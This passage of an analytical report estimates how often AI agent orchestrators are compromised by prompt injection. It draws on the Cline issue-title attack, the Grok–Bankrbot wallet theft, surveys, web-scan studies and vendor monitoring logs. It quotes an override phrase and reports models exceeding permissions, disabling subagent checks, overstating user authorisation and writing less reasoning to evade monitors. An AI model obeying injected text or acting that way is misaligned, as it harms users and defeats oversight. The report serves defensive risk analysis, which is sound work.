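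Khan had tested the attack on a copy of the repository, and the agent obeyed every time. Yet in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attacks on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of any model. Khan's attack probably worked more often because Cline's system inserted the title directly into the agent's instructions, so the model had little to distinguish the stranger's text from the operator's. Khan's wording also made the command look like a routine step before the real work. A good benchmark score is little protection if the operator's software puts the attack in the agent's instructions.

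Someone found Khan's public test copy. On 28 January, an unknown person filed a bug report with a similar title in Cline's real repository, then closed it within minutes and renamed it "user error". Khan had been checking Cline's public records for signs of an attack and, from 31 January, saw unusual failures in the overnight release process. The failures matched traces left by a tool Khan had published for this kind of tampering.

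Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February and began replacing its credentials. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working credentials, and told Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked all the credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that the company had deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline published a clean version and withdrew the altered one about eight hours later.

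Cline was the only direct victim, but an unknown number of its users were also affected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog post reporting about 4,000 downloads. The number of compromised machines may have been lower, because one person can download a program several times and automated systems download programs too. The harm to each user was also limited, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, although users had not agreed to install it, and Cline found no other changes to its tool.

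Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving an unauthorised demonstration. Bargury recovered the deleted bug report from a public archive and found that the account behind it had also targeted a repository that another company had set up for people to find flaws in. Khan was less sure about the motive and, before the altered version appeared, had also been unsure how the attacker first got in.

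Bargury reconstructed the attack from public GitHub records, which do not include a log of what the agent did after reading the hostile title. The inference that the agent obeyed the title is still strong, because the title, the tampering and the stolen credential fit together closely, and the agent had obeyed similar text in Khan's tests.

Despite the title of Bargury's report, there is no evidence that the hijacked agent directed another agent. The hijacked agent sorted bug reports, and the release process that the attacker tampered with was ordinary scheduled software. The software the attacker delivered, OpenClaw, was an agent, but it took no orders from the hijacked one.

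### The theft from Grok's wallet

The attack behind the theft on 4 May 2026 passed from one AI system to another. Grok is a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is a separate agent that can transfer cryptocurrency when it reads a command in a post. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

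CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the attack from public posts and the transaction record. Someone asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply gave the decoded text, an instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and transferred three billion tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The original post has been deleted, so the details of how the attacker disguised the instruction come from other people's descriptions of it.

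The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) reports that the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token. CryptoSlate's review indicates that the token gave the wallet wider powers to make transfers. Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned.

The attacker emptied one wallet, but it is less clear who bore the loss. Bankr's developer said that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet, while the AI Incident Database also lists other holders of the token among those harmed. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), whose text is marked as AI-generated, classifies the event as an incident with actual harm. The OECD and the AI Incident Database describe the same theft, so a count that combines their records should include it only once.

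Grok was not an orchestrator in the usual sense, because it had not planned a task and assigned part of it to Bankrbot, and the two systems belonged to different companies. Whether Grok was compromised is debatable, since the attacker was its user and it did what that user asked. Bankrbot was more clearly compromised, because it followed an outsider's instructions to spend the wallet's money.

For Bankrbot, however, the attack closely resembled one from a compromised orchestrator. The command came from the account authorized to give it, just as the notification agent in the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues received its hostile instruction from its own orchestrator. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped in either case. A limit on the amount or a list of approved recipients might have, and CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation already described such a list.

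Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one AI system from passing a prompt injection to another. Bankr left that rule out when it rewrote the agent, and has since added a stronger block.

Outsiders could reconstruct the Cline attack and the wallet theft because the evidence was public. Khan could inspect Cline's release records, Bargury could recover a deleted bug report, and Bankrbot announced its own transfer, which was also visible on the blockchain. Most orchestrators handle private email, files and code, and they instruct their subagents in messages that outsiders never see. If an attacker hijacked one, only the company running it would have the records to prove it, and even that company might misjudge what had happened, as Cline did when it gave its mistaken assurance. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence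 that attackers rarely succeed against orchestrators.

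## Can incident reports and logs be turned into a rate?

Estimating how often attackers hijack orchestrators in real use requires a count of hijacked sessions, a count of all sessions over the same period, and the chance that someone would notice a hijack. No public source appears to supply all three. The best published counts come from AI developers who searched their own logs, but these are counts of models overstepping their instructions with no attacker involved.

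If every reported case is genuine, the three numbers combine as

rate = hijacks found ÷ (sessions × chance of finding a hijack).

Suppose the company running the office assistant finds two hijacks in a million sessions. If it finds 90% of hijacks, the true rate is about 2 in a million. If it finds only 5%, the true rate is about 40 in a million. The company can't tell which rate is closer to the truth unless it knows what share of hijacks it finds.

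Incident databases contain part of the first number and neither of the others. They collect events that somebody noticed and made public, but not the sessions in which nothing happened. Vulnerability lists record flaws in products, not attacks, so EchoLeak counts once however many times attackers used it. Company surveys have a denominator, but it is the number of companies that answered, and few respondents can know how many incidents they missed.

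### Errors in both directions

The count leaves out hijacks that nobody notices, and Tenet's planted commands showed how easily standard security software can miss one. A company that does notice a hijack may prefer to keep it private.

The number of reported incidents also depends on who is looking for them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a series of disclosures that began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within three weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported cases of their own, and another had emerged involving Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Anthropic started searching its records because of OpenAI's announcement and had found three incidents by the second day, the earliest from April. A chart of these cases by date of report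 would show a sudden rise in the summer, although some were months old. No attacker had hijacked the models, but reports of hijacks could easily cluster in the same way.

Other errors raise the count. Adding up the totals of several databases would count some events twice, such as the wallet theft. Counting database entries would also include OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), which is based on a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to the entry's explanation, the underlying article describes no specific AI incident.

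These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different events. Successful hijacks are missing from the record when no one reports them, while loose definitions add mistakes that agents made on their own. The total could be roughly right by luck and still consist mostly of those mistakes.

### The 88% survey figure

One of the most widely quoted figures comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents. It reports that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to AI agents in the previous twelve months.

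Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) reports a survey of 750 people, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, which the polling company Opinion Matters conducted for Gravitee in December 2025. The respondents were chief information or technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering and heads of software platforms, at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. They probably know a good deal about their companies' systems, but the survey covers larger firms in two countries and records what respondents believed had happened.

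The definition of an incident is the bigger problem. It includes suspected incidents, and Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission. nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* quotes a respondent whose agent was supposed to have read-only access but was making calls with greater permissions. None of these cases requires an attacker, so the 88% could include many hijacks or almost none.

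Gravitee also reports that 47% of the respondents' agents were neither actively monitored nor secured. A firm can suspect an incident involving an unmonitored agent, but it would struggle to establish whether hostile text caused it.

As the figure spread, some of its qualifications disappeared. Gravitee's March press release says over 80% of firms in all major industries are "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks", without mentioning that the figure includes suspected incidents. The headline at nocode.tech also presents suspected incidents as failures that companies have "seen", and the article gives the number of organisations as 919 instead of 750.

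Even if all the incidents were confirmed hijacks, the survey's figure of 88% of firms per year could not be converted into a rate per session without knowing how many sessions the firms ran. Suppose that every firm ran *n* sessions a year and that each session independently had the same chance *p* of a hijack. The share of firms with at least one hijack would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 88% when *n* times *p* is about 2.1. The same survey result would therefore fit a rate of about 2 in 10,000 if each firm ran 10,000 sessions, or about 2 in ten million if each ran ten million.

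Other surveys give very different shares. In one published by Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 65% of respondents reported incidents. The Paypers, a trade news site, names Token Security as the sponsor. Five days earlier, the same body had released a survey that gave a figure of 47% (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Zenity, the company behind the AgentCore demonstration, sponsored that survey.

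| Survey | Sponsor | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, December 2025 | Gravitee | 750 | Experienced or suspected incident | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 418 | Agent-related incident | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, published April 2026 | Zenity | – | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |

Gravitee's survey, which counted suspected incidents, produced the highest share, though the surveys also differed in whom they asked. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, while 47% reported a security incident. Some respondents therefore did not count an agent exceeding its permissions as a security incident, although the respondent whose example nocode.tech quotes apparently did.

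None of the three surveys can supply the missing count of sessions. In the Token Security survey, 82% of organisations had agents running without their knowledge, so most respondents could not have counted their agents, let alone the agents' sessions.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs, four in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's searches of its own records come much closer to a usable rate. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In three incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents involved six runs, because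 four runs attacked the same company.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and a far larger search of about 481 million transcripts. These included records from its security researchers, tests unrelated to hacking, training exercises and logs of subagents. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

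| What counts as a case | Cases | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, July search | 3 | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| Run involved in an incident, July search | 6 | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 4.3 in 100,000 |
| Incident, September search | 4 | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 4.3 in 10 million |
| Incident, September search | 4 | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 8.3 in a billion |

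The rate falls about 2,600-fold from the first row to the last, even though the number of incidents rises. It fell because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a model had little or no opportunity to attack a real company, not because the models became safer between July and September.

The first rate is much more relevant than the last to someone about to give a model a hacking exercise on a machine that may be online. Even the first rate may be too low, because all the incidents occurred in exercises built by one outside partner, and the 141,006 runs may include many exercises without the same fault. The last rate describes how rare such events are across all of Anthropic's records, and applying it to the hacking exercise would give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

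A count can also miss cases that the reviewer would have recognised, as happened in the first search. To work quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the set only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The July count therefore missed one of the four incidents now known. Dividing four by 141,006 would also be wrong, because the fourth incident came from outside those runs.

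Nobody knows how many cases both searches missed. Statisticians sometimes estimate this by comparing two independent searches of the same material. If the first finds *a* cases, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. These searches were not independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second, and a case that misleads one AI reviewer may well mislead another. The first search found three cases and the second found four, with three in common, so the formula gives a total of four, but this is weak evidence that no cases were missed.

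Monitors can miss serious incidents. Anthropic tested whether several kinds of monitor would have caught the first three incidents. One kind, which relies on a model's written reasoning, would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor treated the upload as harmless because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

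When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. A count based only on victims' reports would have been zero.

The models in these incidents were pursuing the task Anthropic had given them, so the incidents were not hijacks. Each incident also involved a single model working alone, so they provide no rate for orchestrators. They may also make hijacks look easier to detect than they are. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, whereas an attacker can instruct a model to leave the action out of its report to the user.

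### What monitoring logs measure

Anthropic also monitors the use of its models inside the company. For Claude Opus 5, it reports attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, an automated check wrongly blocked a proposed code change, and an early version of the model ran the check on its own machine to find which part had triggered it. Another early version guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service.

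A completion is normally one response from a model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. If sessions averaged 100 completions and every attempt occurred in a different session, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that 1% of sessions contained an attempt. If the attempts clustered in a few sessions, the share could be far smaller. Comparing the published limit with a rate per session therefore requires knowing how the attempts were spread across sessions.

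Anthropic again puts the rate below 0.01% for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. Its examples include very rare cases in which the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. To get around restrictions, the model also sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. These cases are direct evidence that an orchestrator can misuse its position without an attacker. A subagent launched this way could receive an order that the user never approved, but the case should not be counted as a compromised orchestrator.

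Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used old conversations to estimate how the model would behave. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, cut each conversation off before its final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete that turn. An AI model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

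| Model | Severity 1 or 2 | Severity 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.46% | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.62% | 34 tasks (0.063%) |

Astra's rate rises more than 200-fold when the threshold is lowered from severity 3 to the milder levels. The behaviour at severity 3 could still be alarming. In one case, an employee asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the employee wanted an hourly helper to monitor code checks, and Astra gave it far broader permissions than the job required.

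The simulation was fairly realistic. When another AI model had to pick the real conversation out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. But the figures count flags raised by a monitor, and OpenAI considers them more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it. They also don't measure how Astra responds to an attacker, because the simulation replayed employees' tasks without adding hostile instructions.

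OpenAI's live monitoring gives a rate at most a tenth of Astra's simulated one. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most about one per 20,000 sessions. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. The models were different, and "moderate" may not correspond to severity 3, so the gap does not show that behaviour had become worse.

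According to OpenAI, the live monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but employees tend to report what they can see, and those cases may be the easiest to detect. OpenAI also found that telling Astra a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write less of that reasoning down, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only its reasoning. An attacker could include the same warning in an injection. OpenAI's main monitor also checks the model's actions, which should make the warning less effective, but a detection rate measured on ordinary misbehaviour may still overstate how often the monitor would catch hijacks.

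### Why alarms are not hijacks

Companies that run injection detectors on real traffic could in principle publish the number of alarms per session, but none appears to have done so. Anthropic's comparison of its old and new detectors gave only the ratio of their false alarms. SoftwareSeni reports that Google's security researchers scan about three billion web pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The denominator there is web pages, many of which agents may never read.

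An alarm rate would still need a large correction, because hijacks are probably rare and detectors make mistakes. Suppose that attackers hijack 1 session in 100,000, and that a detector catches 90% of hijacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal sessions. In ten million sessions, the results would be:

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
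| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,090 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. A company that reported every alarm as a hijack would overstate the rate about a hundredfold, even though its detector was right 99.9% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 normal sessions in a million.

False alarms at such rates are realistic. *Prompt Injection Detection at 100,000 Requests Per Day* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, notes that a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 2% would wrongly block 1,000 to 2,000 requests a day at that volume. If 1 request in 100,000 were a hijack, the system would receive one hijack a day. The post also describes monitoring only 10% to 20% of traffic to save money. A detector that catches 90% of the hijacks in the monitored traffic would then find between 9% and 18% of all hijacks.

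If the detector's error rates are known exactly, an estimator can correct for them:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of hijacks caught − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the alarm rate is 0.1009%, and the formula returns the correct answer of 1 hijack in 100,000. But the result depends on the difference between the alarm rate and the false-alarm rate, which is tiny compared with either rate. If the company believed its false-alarm rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate 12 hijacks in 100,000. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. An error of a tenth in the false-alarm rate is enough to make the calculation useless, and that rate can change whenever users give the agent a new kind of work.

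Agents that misbehave on their own make the correction even harder. A detector that looks for suspicious actions would probably flag an agent that took a secret key to read Slack messages, whether or not an attacker had told it to. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra did something this serious in about 0.06% of tasks. If real sessions were similar, such behaviour would outnumber hijacks by about 60 to 1 at the example's hijack rate.

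Checking every alarm by hand would help if the checkers were extremely accurate. If they recognised all 90 real hijacks but also mistook 1% of the false alarms for hijacks, they would confirm 190 cases, and more than half would be wrong. To do better, they would need to trace each suspicious action to the text that prompted it, which in a multi-agent system may be in a different agent's log.

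## How much does exposure to untrusted content change the estimate?

No public log gives the rate, but we can estimate it from three quantities: how many untrusted items an orchestrator reads, how often such an item carries an attack, and how often an attack works. The first two can change the estimate by a factor of thousands. On the best available figures, an orchestrator that reads random web pages would be compromised in about three of every million tasks. If a determined attacker can write to the same orchestrator 15 times, the chance of compromise is about 2%.

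### The formula

Suppose an orchestrator reads *n* untrusted items, a share *q* of such items carry an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*. One item then compromises the orchestrator with probability *qs* and does no harm with probability 1 − *qs*. If the items are independent, the chance that none of them does any harm is (1 − *qs*)^*n*, so

P(compromise) = 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*.

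When *nqs* is small, the result is almost exactly *nqs*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office assistant reads 1,000 emails, one email in 2,000 carries an injection, and 2% of injections work. Then *nqs* is 1%, and the full formula gives 0.995%. In this range, doubling any of the three numbers nearly doubles the estimate.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but that isn't true when one person plants the same text in many places. Successes then cluster, as they do with repeated attempts on a benchmark, so *nqs* is too high.

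It also assumes that *s* is the same for every attack, which the scores for Claude Opus 4.5 contradicted. A worse error arises when *q* and *s* rise together, because attackers write more and better attacks for targets they care about. Multiplying an average *q* by an average *s* then gives too low an answer. It is safer to calculate *nqs* separately for each source, such as email, web pages and bug reports, and add the results.

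### How often a web page carries an injection

The most useful figure for *q* on the open web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and substituted synonyms to produce 3,963 variants. They then searched for these variants in every page and its HTTP headers, which are technical notes that a web server sends with a page but browsers don't display.

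The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. They kept only the matches that served as instructions to an automated system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The higher figure also in circulation, about 1 in 78,000, wrongly includes injections found outside the 1.2 billion pages. It comes from dividing a total of 15,387 injections by 1.2 billion, but the researchers found 3,312 of those injections through targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

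Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for several reasons. Their search phrases would miss injections that are disguised, worded in a new way or written in another language, and a text search can't find instructions inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login. A hostile site could also show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to the archive's crawler. The researchers don't estimate how many injections they missed.

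However, the count may be too high to use as an estimate of harm, because most of these injections contain no dangerous instructions. The table covers all 11,722 pages from the three sources, and a page can appear in more than one row.

| What the injected text is for | Pages |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 7,311 |
| Stopping AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 3,358 |
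| Exposing automated visitors | 2,356 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,257 |
| Running a command (also counted as disruption) | 141 |
| Disclosing secrets or the system's instructions | 10 |
| Unclear | 1,460 |

About 1.3% of the pages with injections contain text meant to run a command or obtain data. If the same share applies to the Common Crawl pages, an agent would encounter such an injection on about one page in ten million. Many of the other injections are site owners' attempts to keep AI systems away from their work.

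An agent may not receive the injected text. About 45% of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which never reach a model that gets only the text of the page. The value of *q* also depends heavily on what counts as an injection. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, scanned 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts.

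Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, promotion, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google found that these showed little skill, and it saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

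Google gives no total, so its scan can't supply a second value for *q*. The scan did find that malicious injections rose 32% over three months. If that rate had held, they would have increased less than fourfold between October 2025 and December 2026. A fourfold increase matters, but it is small compared with the differences between deployments.

### How often models obeyed these injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the full server response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They checked all 5,200 model responses by hand.

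Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with snapshots and 0.2% with full responses. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. About a quarter of the full-response runs failed, mainly because the input was too long for the model, so the low rate for full responses is partly misleading.

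The smallest models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of all runs and in 8% of runs with plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These percentages are only a rough guide to *s* for an orchestrator. The models had no tools, so obeying an injection could mean only answering in German. The test also gave every wording equal weight, even though 54 templates account for 95% of the injections found on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found templates repeated across multiple domains. An agent that resists the most common templates will therefore resist most of the injections it encounters on random pages.

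### Three deployments

The first deployment is an orchestrator confined to a private code repository that only employees can write to. It reads almost nothing from outsiders, so its chance of compromise by this route is close to zero whichever model it runs on. The chance rises if the company connects it to anything outsiders can write to. For example, the false error reports in the agentjacking attack could reach an agent working on private code.

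The second orchestrator reads 200 random web pages for each task. With *q* at 1 in 124,000, it meets an injection in about 0.16% of tasks. If *s* is 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, an injection compromises it in about 3 of every million tasks. (Using all 15,387 injections would give 0.26% of tasks and about 5 in a million.)

In the third deployment, a determined attacker can write to the orchestrator 15 times, perhaps through a public email address. All 15 messages carry an attack, so *q* is 1 for them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and in 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, which was tested on a later set of attacks.

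| Deployment | Attacks met | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Almost none by this route | Close to zero |
| 200 random web pages per task | 0.0016 per task, on average | About 3 in a million per task |
| Determined attacker, Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Determined attacker, GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

The estimate in the last row is about 26,000 times the one in the second row, or would be about 17,000 times with the higher count of web injections. Most of the gap comes from exposure. The second and third rows use the same model and benchmark but differ about 6,200-fold because one orchestrator meets 15 attacks and the other hardly ever meets any. Moving from Opus 5 to Astra, with its different attacks and safeguards, adds only a factor of about four.

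If the true number of web injections were 100 times higher than estimated, the second orchestrator would meet an injection in about 15% of tasks, but the chance of compromise would still be only about 3 in 10,000. The two deployments would have similar risks only if the model were also much weaker.

The 2.0% and 8.5% apply only when a determined attacker exists, and most deployments may never have one. Some orchestrators also do better against such an attacker. The 6,000 failed attempts that Willison discusses targeted an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, whose instructions told it never to reveal credentials, run code or send data out because of something in an email.

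### Agents do not read random pages

An agent's exposure depends on which pages people send it to, because injections are unevenly spread. The 9,676 pages with injections in Common Crawl belonged to 285 hosts, an average of 34 each. An agent that reads 20 pages on each of ten sites is therefore less likely to encounter an injection than one that reads 200 unrelated pages, but if it does encounter one, it may encounter many.

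Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, and injections were concentrated on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. An agent that mostly opens well-known sites should therefore meet fewer injections than the example suggests. However, rates were elevated even on some popular sites for job listings, web hosting and shopping, so an agent that compares products may meet more.

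The rate can be far higher when a writer expects an AI system to read the text and stands to gain from influencing it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected. They looked for text that software could extract but a person could not see, and found hidden injections in about 1% of the CVs.

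More than 90% of those injections contained no explicit instruction. The applicants had usually added hidden text listing extra skills or invented experience, which is closer to deception than to prompt injection as defined here. At most about one CV in 1,000 therefore contained explicit instructions, which could be more than 100 times the rate for web pages. At one in 1,000, an orchestrator that screened 200 CVs would have an 18% chance of reading at least one hidden instruction, compared with 0.16% for 200 random web pages.

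None of these studies counts injections in private email, where the office assistant would probably encounter most of its attacks. Applying the web figure to an inbox would be a guess, and the CVs show that it could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

### Attackers who choose their targets

An untargeted attacker puts text on a page for any agent that happens to read it, while a targeted attacker picks an agent and puts text where that agent will read it. The difference is clearest on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report that a project's agents may read.

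In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments. They looked in the underlying text for comments that GitHub hides from human readers but agents usually receive. AI models selected the suspicious cases, the researchers removed text that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items.

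The researchers found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. The manual review was essential, because only 32 of the 1,019 items that the AI models had labelled as attacks were genuine. The models had given the other 11 attacks a different label. The count is again a lower bound, since it leaves out attacks in visible text, such as the one on Cline, which used the title of a bug report.

The 43 attacks behind the one-in-3.3-million figure were not spread evenly. Nineteen targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Twenty-four were addressed to a particular kind of agent that the project ran, and nine included the names of that agent's own tools or output fields, which shows that the attacker had studied the system first. One attack on Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, was addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate bug reports. It contained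 instructions for the agent to use its real command tool to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

The average for GitHub can be misleading for a single project, such as Gemini CLI. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in a single sequence, and the first recorded attack on Gemini CLI, in March, was number 21,573. There were three more by number 28,901, in August. That is roughly one attack in every 2,400 items, more than a thousand times the GitHub average. The project stands out because people attacked it, so its rate isn't typical even of large projects, but an agent that reads every new report there would still encounter all four attacks.

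Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. Three recent Claude models and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the attackers' instructions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna followed them in eight cases (19%), seven of which targeted agents that sort incoming reports. If a project received four attacks and its agent ran on Luna, the chance of at least one success would be about 57%, assuming each attack independently had a 19% chance of success. Zero successes in 43 attacks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% for the other models, and possibly more, because 11 of the attacks were copies of the same one.

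The replay also shows that it is risky to borrow *s* from another test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded against Luna 2.94% of the time, the lowest rate of the three GPT-5.6 models. In the replay of real GitHub attacks, Luna was the only model that followed any injected instructions. The replay was simpler than a real deployment, with one response per attack and no protections from the project's own software, so 19% may be too high for Luna in use.

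Text on random web pages probably works less well than test attacks, although some real attacks work at least as well. Dziemian and colleagues describe how contestants on Gray Swan's platform got immediate feedback and could retry before they submitted an attack. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page may never learn whether any agent read it. The benchmark's 0.2% is therefore probably too high for Opus 5 on random pages. Even crude text may work more often on a weaker model. At the smallest models' 8% rate on plain text, the orchestrator that reads 200 random pages would be compromised in about 130 of every million tasks instead of 3.

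On GitHub, systems of several agents can also be exposed through the messages they use to coordinate. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 such messages, hidden from view, in 178 projects. An agent might use one to claim a job before another agent starts it, for example. These messages became about five times as common between June and September 2026, while attacks showed no clear trend. Anyone who can comment can write the same message, and an agent that doesn't check the author could mistake it for an instruction from its own system. Across ten projects, 47 of the messages recorded an approval or a skipped check, and an attacker would have most reason to forge these. Nakibly and Babo found no case of an attacker copying a project's real messages, and they did not test whether the agents check the author.

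### Memory and subagents

The formula gives the chance that a task's reading leads to a new compromise, but a note planted in the orchestrator's memory can compromise later sessions too. Let *c* be the chance per session that an attacker plants such a note, and *m* the average number of sessions before someone removes it. As long as the product is small, the share of sessions under the attacker's control is about

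*c* × *m*.

Suppose the orchestrator that reads 200 random pages treats each task as a session, every successful injection plants a note, and each note lasts 1,000 sessions. About 0.3% of sessions would then be compromised instead of 0.0003%. The true figure would be much lower, because few injections on the web are that elaborate. A targeted attacker has more reason to plant such a note, and needs to succeed only once.

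Injections can also last outside the agent. When Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 GitHub attacks again on 10 November, 34 were still online and unchanged, some in reports that the projects had closed. An agent that searches old reports for duplicates can still read these attacks, so *n* should include old material as well as new.

Subagents add to the orchestrator's exposure through their reports. If they read *n* items, their contribution is approximately *nq* multiplied by the probability that the instruction survives in the report and the probability that the orchestrator then obeys it.

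If an orchestrator sends out five subagents and each reads 200 random pages, together they encounter an injection in about 0.8% of tasks, five times as often as one agent reading 200 pages. Using the office assistant's invented figures (short summaries keep 5% of instructions, and the orchestrator obeys 10% of those), injections would compromise the orchestrator in about 40 of every million tasks. If the subagents copied passages in full and kept 90% of instructions, injections would compromise it in about 730. In this example, changing how the subagents report raises the risk 18-fold, compared with fivefold for using five subagents instead of one.

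## Is there a single prior worth using?

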